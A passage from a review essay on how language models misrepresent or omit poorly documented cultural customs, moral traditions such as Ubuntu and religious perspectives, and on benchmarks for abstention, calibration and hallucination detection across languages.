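Numerical estimates show the same flattening. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, the models' estimates differed between societies by less than half as much as the survey results did. The models were also poor at judging which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with a correlation between estimated and actual ratings of 0.23 to 0.33 for the average scenario. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. The researchers suggest this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences over behaviour they consider vulgar.

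Models may also make stories from different traditions more alike, although the evidence is thin. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for stories in three Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic (which performers in Rajasthan sing in front of a painted scroll), classical Tamil Sangam poetry, and Bengali folk tales. Software then converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical meaning. The models' stories were closer to authentic texts from the right tradition (0.55 to 0.66) than to those from the other two (0.41 to 0.56), so they captured something of each tradition. But the models' stories from different traditions also resembled one another (0.52 to 0.66).

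Rathore interprets this as partial homogenisation. However, the paper does not give the same score for the authentic texts, so one cannot tell whether 0.66 is too high. The stories were also similar for other reasons, since the same two models wrote them all to the same short length. The study covered only 54 stories and included no significance tests, so it is best treated as a trial of the method.

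### The account that gets left out

When sources disagree, a model may give the more common account as if it were the only one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents ElephantBench, a test of 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which web pages conflict. The researchers checked that independent sources supported each account, then asked 32 models the questions without giving them access to documents. An answer counted as complete only if it included every verified account and nothing false.

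The best model, Kimi K3, gave complete answers to 52.4 per cent of the questions, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 at about 50 per cent. On nearly all the questions they didn't answer completely, these three models gave one account and left out the other.

Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents supported each account in the web collection they had drawn the questions from. Additional documents for the more common account mostly helped models produce at least one correct answer, while additional documents for the rarer account helped them give both. An increase of one standard deviation in the rarer account's documents was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in complete answers. Getting a minority custom into a model's answers therefore probably requires adding text that describes that custom, not just more text on the subject.

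Some of the accounts missing from the models' answers were already in the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers rose by 14 points when it could reason at length before answering, although it had no new information. But reasoning slightly lowered the scores of the two smallest Qwen 3.5 models with a reported comparison. In some of the answers that got worse, the model came to treat one account as the consensus while reasoning.

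These figures don't directly measure how models treat cultural minorities. One ElephantBench question, for example, is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some pages give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Mentioning only the first date does no great harm. But the two accounts of the "dumb" kola nut each describe what some Igbo people do, so leaving one out misrepresents them.

In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) tested how GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 describe nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the Hani, whom people in Thailand call the Akha. The models answered open questions about each people in English and Chinese, and separate yes-or-no questions about the same facts. About a third of the 396 open answers described the people only as one country's minority or had a related fault, such as mentioning ties across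 the border only as an afterthought. In one case, a model answered yes when asked directly whether the Hani and the Akha share a culture, but wrote in a longer description of that culture that it had no connection across the border.

### Telling missing knowledge from unused knowledge

Such contradictions suggest testing a model by asking it directly about a point it got wrong. *TALES* did this with 1,683 questions. For example, one story included *pakhala*, a fermented rice dish, in a wedding feast in Odisha, where people don't normally serve it at weddings. The resulting question was which of three local dishes is typically not served at wedding feasts.

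On average, the six models answered 77 per cent of the English questions correctly and 60 per cent of those in Indian languages. They did about as well on questions based on their own mistakes, scoring between 71 and 87 per cent in English. So for most of their errors in English, the models had probably learned the relevant fact but did not use it while writing the story.

Guessing can explain only a little of this. Of the 568 English questions, 245 were multiple-choice or true-or-false. Even if each of these had offered just two options, a model would have had to answer about 71 per cent of all the questions correctly without guessing to score 77 per cent. A more serious problem is that the questions contain hints. A question asking which dish doesn't belong at a wedding reveals that one of them doesn't, but a model gets no such hint when it writes the story. Some questions also test something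 other than local knowledge, such as whether a model can recognise a cliché.

Guessing matters much more in the study by Arif and colleagues. When told the country, the three models chose the right one of two options 76, 84 and 87 per cent of the time, but gave the right advice in their own words only 58, 63 and 75 per cent of the time. After a correction for random guessing, the two-option scores correspond to knowing about 51, 67 and 75 per cent of the answers. These figures are close to the scores for advice in the models' own words, which suggests that the models had little unused knowledge.

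Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the questions asked about ties that really exist, so a tendency to say yes may have inflated the apparent knowledge. The researchers found that reversing the order of "yes" and "no" in the instructions made almost no difference, but only questions about ties that don't exist would reveal such a tendency.

A better test uses open questions that name the culture but don't hint at the mistake. If a model writes a story in which an Igbo host passes around kola nuts as a snack, a tester can ask what an Igbo host does with a kola nut before the guests eat it. If the answer describes blessing the nut, the model had learned the custom but didn't use it in the story, so a reminder in the instructions may be enough. If the model fails in every wording and language, the passage-completion test that Calderon and colleagues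 used can show whether it ever learned the custom.

The *TALES* results suggest that both problems are common. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 76 per cent of the English questions based on its own mistakes, but only 57 per cent of those in Indian languages. Most of the models also made more errors in stories set in towns and villages of under 100,000 people than in those set in big cities. Cultural and factual errors increased the most, as one would expect if the training data contains less about small places.

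### How the language of the question changes the culture

The language of a question can affect which culture a model's answer reflects, even when the user names no country. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, with no cultural references. They put these to five small and medium-sized open models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, then translated all the answers into English. Another model, given only the English text, labelled each answer as Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. Most of the labels matched the language of the original question.

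The labels did not include "none of these", so even an answer with barely any cultural content had to be given one of them. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, allowed a verdict of no bias. They used 100 questions about food, festivals, manners and daily life in both English and Chinese, and concluded that asking in Chinese moved the answers towards East Asia instead of making them neutral. The share of neutral answers is much less certain, because when eight models judged GPT-4o's English answers, one rated 10 per cent of them unbiased and another 99 per cent.

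Language is often a fair clue to where a user lives, since most people who write in Hindi are in India, but it is a poor one when a larger or better-documented country shares the user's language. Ochieng and colleagues had the models write the Mozambican stories in Portuguese. Participants complained that the grammar sounded Brazilian and gave the stories an average of only 24.5 points out of 100 for cultural fit. The five AI models that also scored them, including GPT-5.5, gave them 35 to 45 points more, so an automated check would have missed much of what Mozambicans objected to. The same problem arises in Arabic. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic version of the survey that Eriksson and colleagues used, but none of the four models reproduced the differences between their answers when questioned in either English or Arabic.

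Answering in a particular language can also lead a model to adopt a government's categories. In Sun and colleagues' study, 62.6 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's Chinese answers treated a cross-border people mainly as part of one country or showed a related fault, compared with 10.1 per cent of GPT-5.1's English answers. Both models did this more in Chinese than in English. China officially recognises 56 ethnic groups, each of the nine peoples studied belongs to one of them, and Chinese texts presumably use those categories often. The researchers acknowledge that the effect may come more from this classification than from the language itself.

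Results are mixed on whether using a local language makes answers more accurate. Eriksson and colleagues found modest gains when they used the survey's own languages, and the estimated differences between societies grew but remained too small. In *TALES*, stories in languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Hindi and Tamil, had 56 per cent more errors than English stories. Stories in languages with less text, such as Odia and Marathi, had four times as many as English stories. Most of the increase came from faulty spelling, grammar and word choice. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, mainly because the stories contained fewer cultural details to get wrong.

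Rathore's stories also differed more from the authentic texts when the prompts were in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. But the authentic texts were English translations, and the comparison software was trained mostly on English, so the larger difference may be due more to the measurement than to the stories. Someone testing a model for Mozambique should therefore ask each question in Portuguese both with and without naming the country, and have Mozambicans read the answers.

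## Judging moral questions from poorly documented traditions

A tester can ask an Igbo elder what a five-lobed kola nut means and mark a model's answer right or wrong. A moral question such as "Should I take a job abroad when my parents need me at home?" has no agreed answer. Members of the same family may disagree about it, as moral philosophers do. A tester can still check whether a model describes a tradition accurately and whether it ever reasons from that tradition when someone asks for advice.

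Defaults are also harder to notice in moral advice than in advice about birthday presents. "Only you can decide what is right for you" implies that the decision belongs to one person, although it sounds neutral. In many traditions, people would first want to settle who else has a say. Readers who already see the decision as one person's are unlikely to notice the assumption, while others may take it for the view of a well-informed, impartial adviser.

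### One dilemma, three answers

In *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, Tlaie (2024) gave several models a dilemma about someone called Onyx, who has the chance to study abroad. A local project that many people rely on depends heavily on Onyx's work, and others in the community fear it would suffer if Onyx left.

A consequentialist compares the results for everyone. Suppose the project is a clinic that treats 500 people a year and would close for a year without Onyx. If Onyx would come back as a doctor and treat many more people over a career, Onyx should go. If the degree would mainly benefit Onyx, the clinic probably matters more.

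A duty-based answer in the tradition of Immanuel Kant depends on what Onyx owes and what the community may demand. If Onyx promised to finish the project, that promise counts even if breaking it would do more good. If there was no promise, Onyx is probably free to go, and the neighbours must not treat Onyx merely as a tool for running a clinic.

*Ubuntu*, an isiZulu and isiXhosa word meaning roughly "humanness", is also the name of a southern African ethical outlook often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In 2007, Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who works in South Africa, turned this outlook into an explicit principle: an act is right insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord. People are in harmony when they share a way of life and show solidarity. They share a way of life by thinking of themselves as "we" and willingly taking part in common projects,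 and they show solidarity by helping one another live well for the other person's sake. In later work, Metz asks people to honour such relationships, not simply to produce as much harmony as possible, so a village may not mistreat one member to bring the others together.

This principle counts against Onyx leaving without talking to the neighbours. It also counts against forcing Onyx to stay, because people who cooperate under pressure don't share a way of life, and because solidarity includes wanting Onyx to flourish. Onyx and the neighbours should therefore work out a plan together. Onyx might train a successor, leave a few months later and keep advising the clinic from abroad, while the community helps pay for the journey.

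All three approaches could lead to the advice that Onyx should leave after a proper handover. But suppose a replacement is ready, Onyx never promised to stay, and Onyx leaves one night without a word. The clinic carries on and no promise is broken, so simple versions of the first two approaches give little reason to object. On Metz's account, Onyx has treated the neighbours as strangers, which is wrong in itself. A consequentialist could reach a similar verdict by counting the neighbours' hurt feelings, and a Kantian could do so by adding a duty of gratitude. But a model that never draws on Ubuntu may give Onyx sensible advice that doesn't address whom Onyx has talked to or what the community owes Onyx in return.

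Metz's principle is only one reading of Ubuntu, and scholars dispute whether Ubuntu is a single theory at all. The philosopher Jason van Niekerk has defended a version in which the basic aim is to become a fuller person through good relationships. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued in 2013 that Ubuntu had reached its end as a moral guide for modern South Africa, and Metz published a reply. The definition that Tlaie quotes describes Ubuntu as a collection of values and practices whose details vary between ethnic groups. A model's answer that "Ubuntu says Onyx should stay" is therefore too strong, and a good answer would mention whose version it uses.

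Tlaie included the dilemma partly because Western philosophers have written extensively about individual rights and the common good, while African thought on them has received much less attention. But the test could not show whether the models used Ubuntu. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which was also being tested, sorted the answers into eight schools of thought. The paper discusses seven of these by name, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and none is Ubuntu. An answer that followed Metz would probably have received a Western label. One of the questions also asked for a compromise that respects both "the interconnectedness of people and individual rights", which already states half of the answer.

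The results are now mostly of historical interest. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, tended to give utilitarian answers, while small open models such as Llama 2 7B tended to give answers based on duties and values. Repeated answers to the same question often fell into different moral schools. In a side experiment that is more useful to testers today, Tlaie altered the internal activity of Gemma 2B, a small open model, while it answered a question about whether someone should report a parent who had committed a crime. Pushing the model towards duty or consequences changed its reasons, but in the published example it still advised reporting the parent. A tester who records only a model's verdicts could easily miss the moral reasoning behind them.

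### Whose morality the models express

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested whether Chinese models answer moral surveys like Chinese people, as they would if models simply absorbed the values of the country that built them. The study gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. One had 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and purity. The other had 19 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of public opinion, about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. Each model answered 20 times under each set of instructions. The researchers compared the averages with the answers of about 1,000 Chinese and American people on the first survey and about 5,000 on the second.

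The models answered more like the Americans on both surveys, whichever country they came from. The researchers scored how similar two sets of priorities were, with 1 for the same pattern and 0 for no relation. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and being made in China reduced this gap by only 0.03. Using Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, each shifted the scores by about 0.04. (Five models refused some of these questions, such as the one on abortion, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison for this survey.)

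A few topics accounted for much of the gap. Models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. They also gave higher ratings to statements about protecting others from harm.

China is well documented, so a shortage of text about its people's values is probably not the whole explanation. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the causes include the large share of English in training data, the practice of training new models on the output of American ones, and fine-tuning for harmlessness, a goal close to what the first survey calls care. They could not test these explanations because the companies keep their training data secret. If fine-tuning is a major cause, more Chinese text alone would not remove the gap. A poorly documented people probably faces both problems, since models have little text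 about its morality and then go through the same fine-tuning.

The comparison shows that the models' answers aren't neutral between the two populations. But a model's distance from a national average is not necessarily a fault. Many people, including many Chinese people, would say a model is right to oppose corporal punishment, no matter how many respondents accept it.

People may judge a real situation differently from how they answer a survey, so *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) used film plots instead, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. People from each country read its plots and wrote down the social rules involved, such as that a married person should not have an affair. GPT-4o did the same, and other people from those countries rated all the rules. GPT-4o's rules were about as accurate as the human ones (slightly less so for China)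 but less specific to the culture, much like the model-written stories that would fit anyone.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate a sample of the rules, first with no country named and then as someone from each country. The ratings given with no country named were closest to those it gave as an American. On a scale where 0 means identical, the difference was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. As in the study of everyday norms by Eriksson and colleagues, these figures compare the model's answers with its own portrayal of each country, not with real people's answers.

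Changing the language may not change the kind of reasoning either. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models sometimes reached different moral judgements in different languages but mostly gave the same kinds of reasons, chiefly utilitarian. If this holds for southern African languages, asking about Onyx in isiZulu could change the advice without bringing the reasoning closer to Ubuntu.

### How far to trust the surveys

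Some tests ask a model what people in a particular country think, so its answers can be checked against surveys. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) had 20 models released between 2020 and 2025 estimate national opinion on moral topics. For each country and topic, the model recalled the local norms, reasoned about them and gave a score from −1 to 1. The researchers compared the scores with averages from the World Values Survey in 55 countries and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey in 39.

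Of the models tested, Claude 3 Opus came closest to the real World Values Survey scores, with a correlation of 0.90. The average correlation across all models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest, and results were weakest in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. This gap would be expected if coverage in the training data matters, but the study did not measure coverage.

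The best model's high correlation is less impressive than it looks. People nearly everywhere condemn theft more strongly than divorce, so a model could score well by ranking the topics in the same order for every country. There is some evidence that models flatten the differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the models it tested placed all countries close together near the middle of most value scales, while survey results were much more spread out.

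The result also depends on how researchers prompt the model. In *EvalMORAAL*, GPT-4o's correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.89. An earlier study with the same lead author, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), reported only 0.50 for GPT-4o on the same 19 topics. There the model gave a number without first recalling the local norms. The model may have changed between studies, but much of the difference probably comes from the method.

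Trivial changes to a question's format can have large effects on a model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions in several formats. They reversed the order of the options, so that a list might start with "not at all important" instead of "very important", and had the models reply either with a number or in words. The answers often moved by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. A change of format could therefore shift an answer by more than a typical difference between countries.

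Leaving out a neutral option can make a model appear to hold a moral view. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also saw such a ranking when GPT-4o had to favour one of two countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They also found that, for both models and people, a culture's position on one or two broad dimensions, such as individualism, was a poor guide to how it compared with other cultures overall.

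The American lean that Haslett and colleagues reported is probably real despite this criticism, because the models leaned the same way on two surveys with different scales, and in two languages. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Asking each question 20 times evens out random variation but not the effect of a fixed format. Khan and colleagues do not call such tests fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers announce their methods in advance and try to overturn their own results. A tester should at least reverse the options, offer a neutral one and reword each question several times.

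Rewording cannot make a national average represent everyone in the country. Suppose 45 per cent of a country says that divorce is never justifiable, 45 per cent says it always is, and 10 per cent refuses to answer. *EvalMORAAL* codes these responses as −1, 1 and 0, so the country's average is 0, the same as in a country where everyone is undecided. Haslett and colleagues found a real example of how much people differ within a country. On the survey about care and loyalty, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's answers.

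A model that learns only the majority view can turn it into a stereotype. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to respond as a Chinese person to the rule that it is bad to work all the time, and its most likely response was to disagree. Actual Chinese annotators moderately agreed with the rule, and younger Chinese workers have been protesting against working twelve hours a day, six days a week. Surveys also record people's verdicts without their reasons. South Africa's average score on divorce, for example, doesn't show whether people based their views on harmony, scripture or personal freedom.

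### Traditions that models know but leave out

Christianity and Islam are well documented, so religion makes a useful comparison. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) measured how often models mention religion when people ask for everyday ethical advice. They collected 343 questions that were not about religion, most of them from real conversations with ChatGPT, on matters such as how to forgive or whether friends may lie to each other. They then surveyed 1,125 Americans, each of whom rated ten questions for whether an answer would be likely to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders.

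The final test consists of the 150 questions on which models' answers differed most from these expectations. Wingate and colleagues asked them of 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only about 8 per cent of the answers mentioned religion, even counting passing suggestions to talk to a rabbi or an imam.

That figure is low partly because the researchers chose the questions on which models and people disagreed most. Across all 343 questions, the average American rating was around 3 out of 5, which meant "maybe". The researchers also told people that they would see "ethical, moral or religious questions" from ordinary conversation, which may have made them think of religion. People may also want something different from a chatbot than they expect to hear from a friend. One of the 150 questions was "How old is the universe?", and GPT-5.4 answered that it is about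 13.8 billion years old without mentioning a creation story, which is hard to see as a failure of moral advice.

The scoring also has problems. A second model judged the answers and gave zero to one that recommended talking to a "spiritual advisor", although mentions of religious leaders were supposed to count. The paper also contradicts itself on grief, which its discussion lists among the topics on which models mention religion least, but its results section puts among those with higher scores.

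Even if the true figure were twice as high, a lack of religious text could not explain it. Wingate and colleagues suspect that safety policies and the incentives in later training favour secular, therapeutic or procedural advice. If they are right, a model trained on more documents about a neglected moral tradition may learn to describe it but still not use it when giving advice.

African political and economic thought may be in this position. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot four questions about development, such as how African countries can achieve it. The 16 answers followed mainstream development economics, listing needs such as infrastructure, good governance and education. None discussed *ujamaa*, the communal socialism of Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere, or any African conception of prosperity, and none mentioned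 the theory that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment. The Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, a critic of aid, appeared once. McKenna and Tshuma acknowledge, however, that models can write about African thinkers when asked.

This was a small, exploratory study, mostly of free versions of the chatbots, and it covered development policy, not personal dilemmas. McKenna and Tshuma don't report how many Western thinkers the answers named. Short answers to broad questions may name hardly anyone, so missing names are weaker evidence than missing ideas. The study can't show whether the models had learned too little about these ideas or knew them but left them out. Asking a follow-up question about each missing idea would help distinguish these explanations.

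A model can define Ubuntu by repeating the saying that a person is a person through other persons. A harder test is to have the model use Metz's account to advise Onyx about the offer, then change one fact at a time. The advice should change a good deal if Onyx has discussed the offer with everyone in one version and plans to leave secretly at night in the other. If it changes only when the clinic would lose more patients, the model is giving consequentialist advice in the vocabulary of Ubuntu. People who know the tradition should grade both the advice and the reasons for it, and note where they disagree.

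### What a model should say

One position is that a model should answer from within the user's own tradition. Tlaie considers it unreasonable to expect one system to match the values of all humanity, and argues that developers must decide whose values a system should follow. An app for a Catholic parish or a Zulu community group could answer from its users' tradition fairly easily, because they would know whose values it followed.

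The objection is that a general chatbot would have to guess the tradition from a name or a language, and might guess wrong. McKenna and Tshuma also had the chatbots complete stories about people with twelve different names. Characters with Black African names usually faced poverty and depended on their families' sacrifices, while a character with the Afrikaans name Schalk had a bursary and a plan for the coming year. A chatbot that repeats these patterns might tell a Zulu student to put family first and an Afrikaans student to pursue a personal ambition. The reply is that a model should adopt a tradition only when the user asks for it or the product's purpose clearly calls for it. The model can also make its answer conditional, as in "On Metz's reading of Ubuntu, you should talk to your neighbours before you accept". A user who has left the tradition, or who belongs to it and disagrees with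 Metz, can then reject the premise.

A harder case for this position is a tradition that supports something harmful, such as beating children. A model can explain what people in the tradition believe without recommending the practice, and can mention members who oppose it. It should not present either group as the only authentic one.

Others would have the model present several traditions and let the user choose. Wingate and colleagues favour a mild form of this. They suggest that a model could mention religious or spiritual support as one possible path, or ask whether the user would like advice from that perspective, but they don't want religion in every answer.

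Critics can fairly object that a grieving person has no use for a survey of the world's ethical traditions. Such a list is also not neutral. If European theories get three paragraphs and "African communitarian values" get one line, readers will infer which ones to take seriously, and someone still has to decide which traditions to leave out. The best reply is to keep the list short and include a tradition only when it would change the advice or raise a question that the others don't. In Onyx's case, Ubuntu meets this test because it raises the question of whether Onyx and the neighbours have discussed the offer together. That question takes one sentence, and Onyx can find it useful without knowing the word "Ubuntu".

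A third option is for the model to admit that its understanding of a tradition is limited. This is honest if the model knows little more than a slogan, and it avoids attributing invented wisdom to elders. But if the model hedges about Ubuntu and then answers confidently in the manner of Kant or a therapist, it still falls back on its default approach. A blanket disclaimer about Ubuntu would also be unwarranted, because philosophers have published a good deal about it in English.

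The model can avoid most of this trouble by saying specifically what it does not know. It could give Metz's account, mention that other scholars read Ubuntu differently, and add that it does not know how people in Onyx's own community would settle such a matter. It could then suggest asking someone there who does. It should be equally open about the rest of its advice and point out that "do what is right for you" also comes from a particular tradition.

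## Admitting ignorance: how often it happens and how it is trained

A model can say it doesn't know how people in Onyx's community would settle the matter even if it knows nothing about them, but most models rarely do. Tests from 2026 found that models differed widely in how often they declined to answer, even when their accuracy was similar, so declining seems to depend at least as much on training as on knowledge.

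### How often models decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a running comparison of models' professional knowledge, asked models 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The models could not search the web and were told to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that declined every question would have scored zero, and 33 of the 36 models tested in 2025 scored below that. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39 per cent, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score (4.8) with an accuracy of 36 per cent, because it guessed less.

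Scores have risen a good deal since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46).

Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, at 68 per cent. Its score of 46 implies that it got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered 10 per cent. When it didn't answer correctly, then, it gave a wrong answer about 70 per cent of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon did this only 11 per cent of the time, so it must have answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly. Someone who can check the answers might prefer Fable 5.1 because it gets more of them right, but anyone who can't is probably better off with Gemini 4 Carbon.

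A model that often declines to answer can have a low hallucination rate and still know little. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, 4 per cent, but its overall score was outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On an earlier version, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, which must have declined nearly everything it couldn't answer.

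AA-Omniscience has few questions on subjects like the kola nut. Jackson and colleagues chose its fields partly for their economic importance. Together the fields account for 44 per cent of American wages, and one sample question is about the heating value of coal coke. A model that declines to answer obscure engineering questions might still invent the meaning of a ritual.

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) is a more useful test of cultural knowledge. It tested 21 models on 1,064 questions in 11 languages about beliefs, customs, history, idioms and cultural symbols. Native speakers wrote the questions, each with a single short answer, from sources in their own languages, such as dictionaries, regional forums and folklore sites. When the researchers looked for direct evidence in English, they found it for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. The table shows the results for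 six of the models, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4 | 1.6 | 48.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-Next | 24.9 | 10.1 | 64.9 | −40.0 |

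The last column uses AA-Omniscience's scoring, under which Claude Opus 4.7 ranks second of the 21 models. Chen and colleagues rank it seventh because their main score counts an abstention half as heavily as a wrong answer, while AA-Omniscience's ignores abstentions. Which scoring is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Fourteen of the 21 models gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

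Only the two Claude models often declined to answer. When they didn't give the right answer, Opus 4.7 gave a wrong one 36 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 66 per cent. For the other 19 models, the figure was between 86 and 97 per cent. The contrast with AA-Omniscience may be partly due to the instructions, since the models in this test apparently received only the question, without any advice to abstain.

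Even so, the habit may carry over from one subject to another. On an older version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, Claude Opus 4.7 second and GPT-5.5 third, although GPT-5.5 was the most accurate. The three models come in the same order in the last column of the table. Three models are too few to prove much, and nobody seems to have run the cultural questions on Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.1.

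Results also varied by language. On Chen and colleagues' main score, which runs from 0 to 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 79.7 in French but 52.8 in Japanese, and Kimi K2.6 got 54.8 in English but 16.4 in Japanese. The Japanese questions were harder, with more about history and belief, so comparing models within one language is safer. Doubao 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, beat GPT-5.5 in Chinese by 55.7 to 44.5 but lost to it in Japanese by 27.6 to 48.0. Each language had only 80 to 151 questions, so small differences in score are unreliable.

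Two features of the test limit how far its results generalise. The researchers tried the questions on three models and often revised those that were too easy, which probably lowered all the scores. The test also leaves out Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. All 11 languages it covers have far more text online than Igbo does, so a similar test on Igbo customs would very likely produce worse results.

### Signs that an answer is wrong

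A wrong answer does less damage if the model marks it as uncertain. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Chen and colleagues measured this by sorting each model's answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model would have an average gap of zero.

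The smallest gap was 34 percentage points, for GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues call this reasonable calibration, which seems generous. The gap was 39 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, and 68 for Qwen3-Next. Most models were right only 20 to 50 per cent of the time when their stated confidence was above 90 per cent, so a user who trusted only the confident answers would still accept many false ones.

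A *hallucination detector*, software that estimates whether a model's answer is wrong, may be more reliable than the model's own statement. It uses the model's internal activity or how much its answers vary when the same question is repeated. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested three detectors on four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They translated questions about capitals, countries and official languages from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and added multiple-choice exam questions in all of these languages except Urdu.

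On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77 per cent in English to about 28 per cent in Bengali and 26 per cent in Urdu. The detectors' performance fell much less. Datta and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50. A detector that used the models' internal activity scored 79 in English, about 74 in Bengali and about 70 in Urdu.

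This comparison somewhat favours the detector, because guessing would give it a score of 50 but would give the models an accuracy close to zero. The humanities exam questions allow a correction for this, since they have four options and guessing gets 25 per cent. On those questions in Bengali, the models' accuracy fell from 66 to about 42 per cent and the detector's score from 79 to about 62, so each lost nearly 60 per cent of its lead over guessing. Detectors therefore work in these languages, but their scores don't always hold up better than the models' accuracy.

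Detectors also need training examples in the target language. When Datta and colleagues trained a detector only on English answers about capitals, its score in Urdu fell to about 52, barely better than chance. Training on all five languages brought it back to 67. A developer who wants a detector for Igbo would therefore need Igbo answers marked right or wrong. They would also need access to the model's internals, because the detectors that relied only on its answers did worse.

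It is less clear that such a detector would notice a gap in cultural knowledge. When asked for the capital of Irion County, Texas, the largest model answered correctly in English and German but invented an answer in the other three languages, so it had learned the fact but could not recall it in those languages. A model may not have learned the meaning of a five-lobed kola nut in any language, and the study didn't separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors caused by failed recall.

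### Training on "I don't know"

How a model behaves when it lacks an answer depends partly on a small set of examples in its fine-tuning data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines the *unfamiliar* examples, which ask for something the model did not learn in pretraining. Suppose one example pairs a question about five-lobed nuts with the correct answer. A model that knows nothing about the subject can't easily learn to derive that answer from the question, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like, in this case short, specific and confident. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and found that models fall back on it when they are later asked other unfamiliar questions.

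They tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, with trivia questions. To see how familiar each question was, they sampled 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model on different versions of the examples:

- The first copy received the correct answer to every question. As the test questions became less familiar, it gave more and more wrong answers.
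- The second received "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question. As the test questions became less familiar, it said "I don't know" more and more often.
- The third received just as many "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions. It declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

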